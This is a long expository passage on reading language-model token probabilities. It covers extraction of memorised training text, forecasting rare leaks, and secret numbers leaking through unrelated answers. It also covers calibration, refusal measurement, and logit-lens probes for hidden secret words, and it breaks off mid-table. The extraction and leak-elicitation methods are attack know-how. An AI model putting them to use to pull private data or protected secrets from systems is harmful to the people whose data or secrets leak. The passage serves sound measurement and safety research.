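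One example shows how misleading the greedy test can be. Researchers gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a passage and scored the next 50. In a token-by-token breakdown, the 37th token would have rank 1 and the other 49 would have rank 0. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different 37th token and produced different text from there on, so the test recorded a failure. But with sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, which was higher than its chance of producing the greedy continuation.

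By the same reasoning as for repeated refusals, a passage with probability p_z in one attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ of appearing at least once in n independent attempts. Rearranging gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance p of success:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

A user would need about six attempts on average to see the passage with a probability of 16.2%, and 17 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages to check the first formula, and the results matched it.

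They then scored 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of company emails that was in the models' training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With enough samples, these figures could reach 9.04% and 16.07%. Those are the maximums under these sampling settings, because the model can't produce a passage if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40.

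Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. It reproduces a passage every time if all its tokens have rank 0, even if the whole passage has a probability of only 5%. If we count a passage as extractable only when it is at least 50% likely to appear, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 samples per passage to match the greedy rate. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can also change which model has the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate under sampling for every number of attempts.

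Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They distinguish extraction, getting a model to write out training text, from memorisation, which covers any way of reconstructing that text from the model. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is evidence that the model memorised it, because the text could not have come from anywhere else, but a failed extraction is not evidence that the passage wasn't memorised.

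### Memorised or easy to guess

A string can have a high probability just because it is predictable. Most readers could complete "Thank you for your" without having memorised any particular email. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by scoring 10,000 spam emails that the model had not trained on. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of them had a 10% chance of appearing, compared with more than 5% of the training passages. This suggests that predictability alone doesn't explain the result for the training passages, but spam may be harder to predict than company email, which would exaggerate the gap.

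Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that every claim of memorisation needs a closely matched comparison. For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, they took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and ran greedy decoding:

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate expected for new passages |
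|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About 24% of the apparent ten-token extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction, but almost none of the 50-token ones could. The only match among the new 50-token passages turned out to be older text that the model could have seen in training.

A matched comparison also shows that a very low probability can indicate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They measured the probability of overlapping 50-token passages throughout each book. After removing the newer book's quotations from older works, they used its highest passage probability as the threshold for memorisation in the older book. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²⁷, the tokens in a 50-token passage have a geometric mean probability of 29%,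 which is a high average for the exact wording of a novel.

By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. To reach the same chance, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at 1,000 per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would produce it. Being in the training data isn't enough to meet either condition, since the model showed almost no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another of the books.

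A suitable newer text doesn't always exist, especially for private records. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a second model as the baseline instead. They split the training records into two halves at random, train one model on each half and subtract their log-probabilities for each token:

advantage = ln p_target(token) − ln p_reference(token)

The target model has seen the record and the reference model hasn't. General patterns, such as the format of a phone number, occur in both halves of the data, so they raise the probabilities from both models and cancel out when the two are compared.

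Suppose a target model gives one patient's diagnosis, influenza, a probability of 30%, and the reference model gives it 28%. The advantage is only 0.07, so the diagnosis was easy to guess. For another patient, the target gives the diagnosis of a rare disease 5% and the reference gives it 0.01%. The advantage is 6.2, because seeing the record made the diagnosis 500 times as likely. The second diagnosis is much better evidence of memorisation, although the target gives it one-sixth the probability of the first.

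In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on invented job applications in which an unstated rule determined each applicant's portal number from other details. The models learned the rule when it was easy and memorised almost none of the numbers, but they memorised more when it was too hard to learn. Stopping training when the model did best on new examples reduced memorisation, but it helped least with details that are rare and hard to predict, as sensitive information often is.

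The advantage can also serve as a training penalty that discourages the target model from giving any token much more probability than the reference does. On student essays and clinical cases, this penalty reduced memorisation to near the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness.

### What a model tends to reproduce

Extraction tests give the model the start of a training passage, which few ordinary users would do. A model that can reproduce a text under these conditions may almost never do so in normal use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, use "propensity" for how often a model reproduces training text in normal use. They sampled text from three open models whose full training data is public and searched that data for matches. Their method counts these matches and doesn't use token probabilities.

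The table shows how often the output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The ranges cover four combinations of model and training collection:

| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence from a similar source to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

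The models rarely reproduced long passages when prompted with ordinary sentences, but often did when given no prompt. The highest figure is for OLMo 3 32B, which reproduced long passages in 41.4% of its unprompted outputs but only about 9% of those that began with training text. Most of its long matches were coding exercises and other code, and another model mostly reproduced licences, code and templates. This text is less sensitive than personal records, but the results show that a model can reproduce more in other conditions than it does in an extraction test.

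Barmina and colleagues compare the two rates with a propensity score, which divides the rate without deliberate elicitation by the sum of that rate and the extraction rate. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. The score is relative, so the researchers also report both rates, since a model whose rates are both 0.01% gets the same 0.5 as one whose rates are both 20%.

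Their results also show a limit of forced answers. When they gave a model the beginning of a training document, it wrote that document's next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a researcher who scored only the expected continuation would have missed them. All three models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so the rates may be quite different for chat models.

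### Small probabilities at scale

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a service that writes millions of replies. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 independent replies is about 63%. To keep the chance of any leak below 1% over a million replies, the chance of a leak in each reply must be no more than about one in 100 million.

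If the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, the 63% doesn't apply to repeated samples of one prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always causes a leak and the others never do. The average leak probability is still 0.1%, and 1,000 randomly chosen prompts have a 63% chance of causing at least one leak. But if a researcher picks one prompt at random and samples 1,000 replies to it, the chance is only 0.1%. Repeated sampling of a few prompts can therefore miss a risk that would quickly show up among many users.

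Researchers can calculate a tiny probability exactly for one prompt and one string. It is much harder to estimate how often a rare output occurs across all the prompts users might send, because the prompts that cause it may be too rare to turn up in a test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of estimate of how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice.

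Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search by weighting each input based on how often it would normally occur. This works only if the search finds such inputs. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal states for ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find any inputs that produce it.

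One version splits each internal state into a part that bears on the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. A thousand recorded states give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original states did. The method assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, points out that the calculation ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If they depend on each other in another way, the estimate can be biased.

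### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may care less about the average than about the most dangerous prompt that a system will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed estimating this from a limited test. As Schwarzer and Niekum describe the method, it converts the probability p of the unwanted output for each test prompt into a score:

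ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, 1% has −1.53, and one in a million has −2.63. The method then uses the highest scores in the test. With 999 prompts, a developer can estimate that about one prompt in 1,000 would score above the highest result, and about ten in 1,000 above the tenth highest. If the logarithms of these shares form a straight line plotted against the scores, extending the line gives the score that one prompt in a million would exceed. This works even if the unwanted output never occurred during the test.

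The forecast can fail if the line bends beyond the tested range, or if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test didn't include. Schwarzer and Niekum designed their password game to cause the second problem. Especially effective prompts made up only 0.32% of each set, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while the 891 prompts used to simulate later use usually contained at least one.

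They found the same kind of error with real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the models safer than they were. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about one-sixtieth of the true value. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so its size isn't typical.

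Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But an accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. They also trained without the safeguard that stops training from raising the risk, keeping the same test prompts throughout. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

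### Leaks without the secret's tokens

A secret can affect what a model writes even if none of its tokens appear. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests, but the number left statistical traces in their answers to ordinary, unrelated requests.

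From these answers alone, the researchers recovered every two-digit secret in their test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of the four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. These are the best results from many combinations of requests and methods, so a typical set of answers would reveal less. With GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, they never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

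A breakdown of the secret's own tokens could look safe in such a case, as it can when the secret is readable only in the model's inner layers. A researcher with access to the full distribution can instead change only the secret in the prompt and measure the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions for an unrelated request. Some difference is almost inevitable, because every token in the prompt affects the calculation. A large difference would show that the secret influences the answer, but not whether anyone could work out the secret from it.

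## What "confident" can mean

When a token has a probability of 98%, people often say the model is confident. They may mean that this token is likely to come next, that the model would give the same kind of answer again, that the answer is correct, or that the model is firmly disposed to act this way. The probability alone supports only the first claim.

Two invented examples show the evidence needed to support the other claims. In one, a user asks how to unlock a phone, and the model's refusal begins with "I", which has a probability of 98%. In the other, a model has a password in its instructions. Its reply begins "The password is", and the next token is "tulip", with a probability of 97%.

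| Claim | For the refusal | For the leak | Extra evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token is likely next | "I" opens 98% of replies | "tulip" follows "The password is" 97% of the time | None |
| The model would give the same kind of answer again | Most fresh replies also decline | Most fresh replies also contain the password | Many sampled replies, grouped by meaning |
| The answer is correct | The model should decline this request | "tulip" is the real password | Comparison with the truth over many similar cases |
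| The model is firmly disposed to act this way | It also declines when the user rewords the request or insists | It also reveals the password to users who ask in other ways | Tests with many prompts and settings |

The 97% applies to the next token only in replies that already begin "The password is". Like the probabilities of the last pieces of "marigold", it depends on the text that comes before.

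An answer can also be repeatable without being correct. A model that has learned a common misconception may state it every time, and a model that makes up a password may make up the same one in every reply. Correct answers can also vary. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mentions the request to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right about three-quarters of the time and would rarely repeat itself.

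### The first token and the written answer

Before asking whether a model would repeat its answer, a researcher needs to know whether the first token matches the answer the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six chat models with multiple-choice questions. Researchers often take the most probable option letter at the first answer position as the model's choice. The study compared that letter with the option each model chose in its written reply, which a classifier identified.

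On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, the exam-style test, disagreement ranged from 51.4% for Llama 2 7B to 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B.

The method can mislead because it compares the answer letters only with each other. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 90%, "I" has 9%, "C" has 0.05% and "A" has 0.02%. The method records "C", but the model will probably write "Sure" and may then choose A. A breakdown of token ranks and probabilities would expose the problem by showing "Sure" at rank 0 and "C" at only 0.05%.

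Refusals caused part of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions. It also refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", while the letter method still recorded an answer to each. Telling the models to start their answers with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

The difference in average accuracy understated how often the written and first-token answers disagreed. Mixtral's two sets of answers differed on 9.0% of MMLU questions, but its accuracy was 66.3% by written answer and 65.9% by first token. Llama 2 7B had a larger accuracy gap, with 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token.

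A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), varied the questions and found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers. The two were about equally stable for Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, larger models had fewer mismatches between first tokens and written answers, so current models may have fewer too. A researcher can check this by generating a sample of replies.

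### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

A written answer that matches its first token may still change the next time the model runs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much its meaning changes:

1. They sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main tests.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
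3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

The result is the semantic entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over all groups c

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c | x), which worked about equally well.

In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If ten replies are all worded differently, but seven name G12C and three name G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If ten differently worded replies to a question about the capital of France all mean Paris, the semantic entropy is 0. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 2.30 for both questions.

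The first token might not distinguish them either, since every reply could open with "The". A full breakdown would show the model's uncertainty about sotorasib at the last letter, but a reader would need to know that this letter mattered.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict which answers were wrong. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the wordings. For longer texts, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions back to GPT-4. Varied answers suggested that GPT-4 had made up the claim.

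The method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. Its results also depend on how finely it groups the answers. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain about a date it had given correctly.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested factual questions and maths problems, but researchers could group refusals by meaning in the same way. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, no" would belong together. If semantic entropy were low and refusals were the largest group, that would be evidence that the model would decline again. Low entropy alone isn't enough, because a model that always helps would also have it. Ten samples are too few to find rare leaks, and the paper's sampling filters could keep some leaks from ever being sampled.

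### Calibration

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so token probabilities are evidence of correctness only if they have a good track record. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares two models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 gave one group of answers an average probability of 96%, and 93% of them were correct. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were correct.

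To summarise calibration in one number, researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by probability and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, over all bins m

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers overall, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf is their average probability. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with an average probability of 95%, of which 80% are correct, and another holds 40 answers with an average probability of 65%, of which 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

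A calibrated model can still be useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. If it assigns every answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

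Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration generally improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. It worsened when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model was biased against choosing.

These were base models. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and found them poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 96% and 4% for two options become 78% and 22%.

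OpenAI reported a similar effect in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU. Post-training made the match significantly worse.

Newer models often show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effects of post-training and the chat template separately. These are their ECE values on MMLU:

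| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training caused most of the increase, although it also made the models more accurate. Gemma 3 4B was especially poorly calibrated. With the chat template, it answered 58% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.42, about what it would get if it were completely certain of every answer it chose. The paper describes scoring all four options, but complete certainty would then give an ECE of only about 0.21, so the figures seem to cover only the chosen answer.

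Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to questions without fixed options. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated regardless of size, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

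One explanation for calibration in base models is that training rewards them for giving high probabilities to the text that actually comes next. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the error. Removing it requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each kind of answer. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't create the same pressure. In one family of Mistral models, a version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between answers did not.

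Studies disagree about how post-training affects calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their base versions with all three methods it compared. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models in the same family had a higher ECE. The effect may depend on the questions and on how researchers measure confidence, so a calibration result from one test may not hold for another.

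*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the usual tests encourage overconfidence. Most give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on leaks or refusals. To test calibration on leaks, a researcher would have to collect many passwords or phone numbers that a model produced, group them by probability, and check how many in each group were real. For refusals, people would first have to agree on which requests the model should decline.

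### Confidence stated in words

Someone who can't see token probabilities can ask a model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested asking for a percentage and asking for a rating on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They compared both with P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues. In P(True), the researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token that means "true".

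They asked about all four options of each MMLU question in turn, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were correct. For post-trained models with the chat template, the average ECE was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for the scale and 0.61 for percentages. A model that stated 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.65, so the models must often have expressed high confidence in wrong answers.

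Token probabilities are not always a better measure of confidence than a model's words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tian and colleagues, who found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. P(True) is the probability of a judgement about the answer, not of the answer itself.

Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues supplied the same proposed answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the scale. Calibration was also worse in that case for every model and method, although some of the differences were small.

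A model's promise to keep a password secret is also generated text, and its wording doesn't show how likely the model is to leak the password. A researcher can measure that likelihood more directly by scoring the password as a forced answer.

### After a chain of reasoning

The probabilities in a reasoning model's reply depend on the reasoning it has just written. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model could have written:

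P(answer | x) = Σ P(chain | x) × P(answer | x, chain)

Suppose a user asks a model how to open a lock without a key. In 55% of its chains of thought, the model concludes that the user is locked out at home, and refuses with 1% probability. In the other 45%, it concludes that the user is planning a burglary, and refuses with 99% probability. The token probabilities for either reply would show near-certainty, but the overall probability of refusal is about 45%.

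A breakdown based on a single chain can also miss a leak. Suppose that in one chain out of 20, the model concludes that the user is entitled to the password and then reveals it with a probability of 98%. After the other 19 chains, the probability is only 0.1%. The overall probability of a leak is about 5%, but a breakdown taken after any of those 19 chains would make the password look safe.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured how much a model's final answer varies between chains of reasoning. When base models reasoned step by step about school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many chains led to other answers. The models were therefore underconfident, if confidence is the share of chains that agree on an answer. Base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but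 overconfident on a harder set.

The models reasoned because the prompt told them to, so dedicated reasoning models may behave differently. The experiment compared final answers, not the token probabilities at the end of each chain, so it supports the disagreement between chains in the lock example but not the near-certainty after each one.

Reading the model's state before it reasons may not solve the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The model was less well calibrated where this prediction was harder, as it usually was with step-by-step reasoning. A safer method is to sample many chains of reasoning, read the refusal or leak probability after each, and average the results. Even a sample of 30 chains has about a one-in-five chance of missing a type of chain that occurs once in 20.

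High token probabilities are also poor evidence that a long task will succeed again. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use language models to carry out research tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's tokens had an average log-probability of −0.2 in routine workflows and −0.27 in more demanding tasks, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 82% and 76% per token. At the lower average, a particular 100-token passage would recur word for word only about once in 500 billion attempts.

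In two of the demanding fields, the chance of success in all of four to six repeated trials was below 5%. This is only indirect evidence about confidence. A success rate of about 50% per trial would produce similar figures, and Ríos-García and colleagues tested several models but give token probabilities for only one.

### Firm dispositions

A breakdown describes a model's answer to one exact prompt, whereas a disposition is what the model would do in many situations, and small changes in format can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B survey questions after a dummy example whose answer was "C". The first-token method gave "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a single letter. A researcher who used only the prompt with the example could have mistaken a copied letter for the model's opinion.

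To find out whether a refusal is firm, a researcher has to reword the request, change the system prompt, try other languages, and press the request over several turns. A refusal probability of at least 98% on each of 1,000 varied prompts is better evidence of firmness than 99.99% on one prompt.

Testing for leaks requires the same variety of prompts, including some written by people trying to obtain the secret. As in the password game, a small test can easily miss the few prompts that work especially well. A model that reveals a password once isn't necessarily prone to revealing it, since it may have responded to an unusual wording that few users would send.

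### The case for measuring probabilities

First tokens can differ from written answers, but Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue against replacing probability measurements with questions to the model. To test a model's grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Asking the model which word is more likely to come next also tests a separate ability, reporting which word it gives the higher probability.

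Hu and Levy compared direct measurements of probability with three kinds of question, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks were predicting words, choosing the more plausible ending of a sentence, and recognising good grammar. In one task, the direct method was to compare the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The indirect method was to ask the model which sentence was better and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as answers.

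Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every comparison. The two methods generally agreed less the further a task or question was from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it fails when asked about that rule. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

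Wang and colleagues reply that questions about knowledge or opinions are harder to turn into a direct comparison of probabilities. With the letter method, a researcher asks a question in words but reads the answer from a token probability, and Wang and colleagues' results show how unreliable this can be.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different measurements. Hu and Levy's direct method scores the text of interest, while the letter method scores a label that stands for an answer. Supplying a password as a forced answer is like the direct method, since the password is the text that would leak. Reading "I" as a sign of refusal is more like the letter method, because the token stands for a whole class of replies and can also begin a reply that isn't a refusal. Hu and Levy's argument therefore supports forced answers for secrets better than it supports first-token estimates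 of refusal.

Their evidence has limits too. They tested no chat models, because OpenAI's interface didn't return those models' token probabilities at the time. They were also studying what models had learned about language, so competence was the right thing to measure. People who study refusals and leaks usually care about performance, so they need to compare the probabilities with what the model writes.

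## Whether the breakdown explains the behaviour

A user asks a model how to kill a process, meaning a running program, and the model refuses. In the breakdown, the opening token "I" has a probability of 95%. This means that most replies to this prompt open with "I", as this refusal does. Using the 95% to explain why the model refused would only restate the outcome as a frequency.

A breakdown describes the output distribution for one prompt, whereas an explanation must also say what would change that distribution. Two invented models show the difference:

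| Prompt | Probability of "I", model A | Probability of "I", model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 95% | 95% |
| "stop" instead of "kill" | 3% | 95% |
| Rule against technical help removed from the system prompt | 95% | 4% |

Model A responded to the verb and model B to the rule, yet their breakdowns for the original request could be identical, so the breakdown can't explain the behaviour.

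The token drawn can explain why one reply to a prompt differs from another. For example, if replies that open with "Sure" usually help, drawing "I" instead can explain why a particular reply didn't. But the draw doesn't explain why "I" had a 95% probability.

A defender of the breakdown can reply that it shows what a causal explanation has to account for. In the refusal "The password is confidential", the explanation has to account for why "confidential" was more probable than the password, "marigold", as the fourth word, and by how much. The breakdown can also rule out some explanations. If "marigold" ranks second in that position, and far lower when the instructions don't contain it, then the refusal can't be explained by saying that the password in the instructions had no effect on the model's output.

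This reply is right, but it supports the breakdown only as a measurement. A researcher has to change something and measure again to establish a cause.

### Changing one element of the prompt

The easiest test is to compare two prompts that differ in one element. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Forbidden Facts* with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model. They told the model to give a truthful one-word answer, without saying a forbidden word, to an unfinished statement such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was "California" in one version of the prompt, "Florida" in another and "floor" in a third.

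Every version contains a prohibition, so the comparison isolates the effect of forbidding the correct answer. Forbidding it cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average. The average is this large partly because the researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least 100-fold.

They measured the change in log-odds, which has an advantage over the alternatives. The odds of token i are its own exponential divided by the sum of all the others:

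pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), over all tokens k other than i

Adding c to the token's logit multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(c) and leaves the bottom alone. The log-odds therefore rise by exactly c, wherever the token started. Here is the effect of adding 2.30 to a logit:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
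|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 points | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 | 2.30 |

The same push changes a token's probability over 40 times as much at 50% as at 99%. Log-probability works well when the probability is near 0 but barely changes when it is near 1. Rank is an even worse measure, because the token at 99% is already first and stays there, while the token at 1% could pass dozens of others if the distribution is flat, or none if one token is far ahead of the rest.

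The rule is exact only if the other logits stay the same, but a new word in the prompt usually shifts all of them. The change in a token's log-odds then shows the total effect on that token relative to all the others.

One replacement can also change several things at once. "Stop" differs from "kill" in tone as well as meaning, so it is better to try several replacements. The element that influences the answer may also be one that nobody thought to vary. When the prompt forbade only "floor", Llama-2 answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Wang and colleagues then described the assistant as being "from California", and the probability fell to 17.7%, below that of "San Francisco". The odds had dropped about 120-fold, although the prompt still did not forbid the word. They found this weakness by studying the model's internal components, one of which responded to "California" whether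 or not the prompt forbade it.

### Following a word through the layers

A language model computes its scores in stages called layers. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer adds a value to each number. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by the table W to get the logits. The logit lens applies this final step to the state after each earlier layer, which gives a breakdown for that layer.

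*interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the method with a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The early layers often produced nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses and the later layers refined them. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at an earlier layer, before the model's final prediction of "oregressive". The token ranked first at the end was usually near the top by the middle layers.

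Howard and colleagues used the lens on 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, or blocks. All 17 begin "I'm sorry, but I", followed by "cannot", "can't" or "don't". The researchers tracked two words at the positions where the model was about to produce them, counting how often each was the top token:

| Block | "sorry" | First token of "cannot", "can't" or "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
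| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Final | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

All 17 instances of "sorry" first reached the top rank at block 22 or 23. The 15 in the last row is odd, because the replies were written by greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. Rounding could have reversed two near ties, such as one between "cannot" and "can".

The analysis does not show that the model decides to refuse around block 22, and Howard and colleagues say that it does not identify a causal decision point. By the time the model scores "sorry", it has already written "I'm". As described earlier, a classifier could predict the refusal from the state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The 17 cases are also all refusals, so they can't show how "sorry" ranks in the same layers when the model is about to help.

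### Looking for hidden words

The lens can also show words that never appear in the output. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and neither the training data nor the prompt contained the word. The researchers applied the lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole reply, and discarded the tokens that the model had written. The highest remaining tokens were their guesses:

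| Method | Models whose word came up at least once in ten attempts | Successful attempts overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
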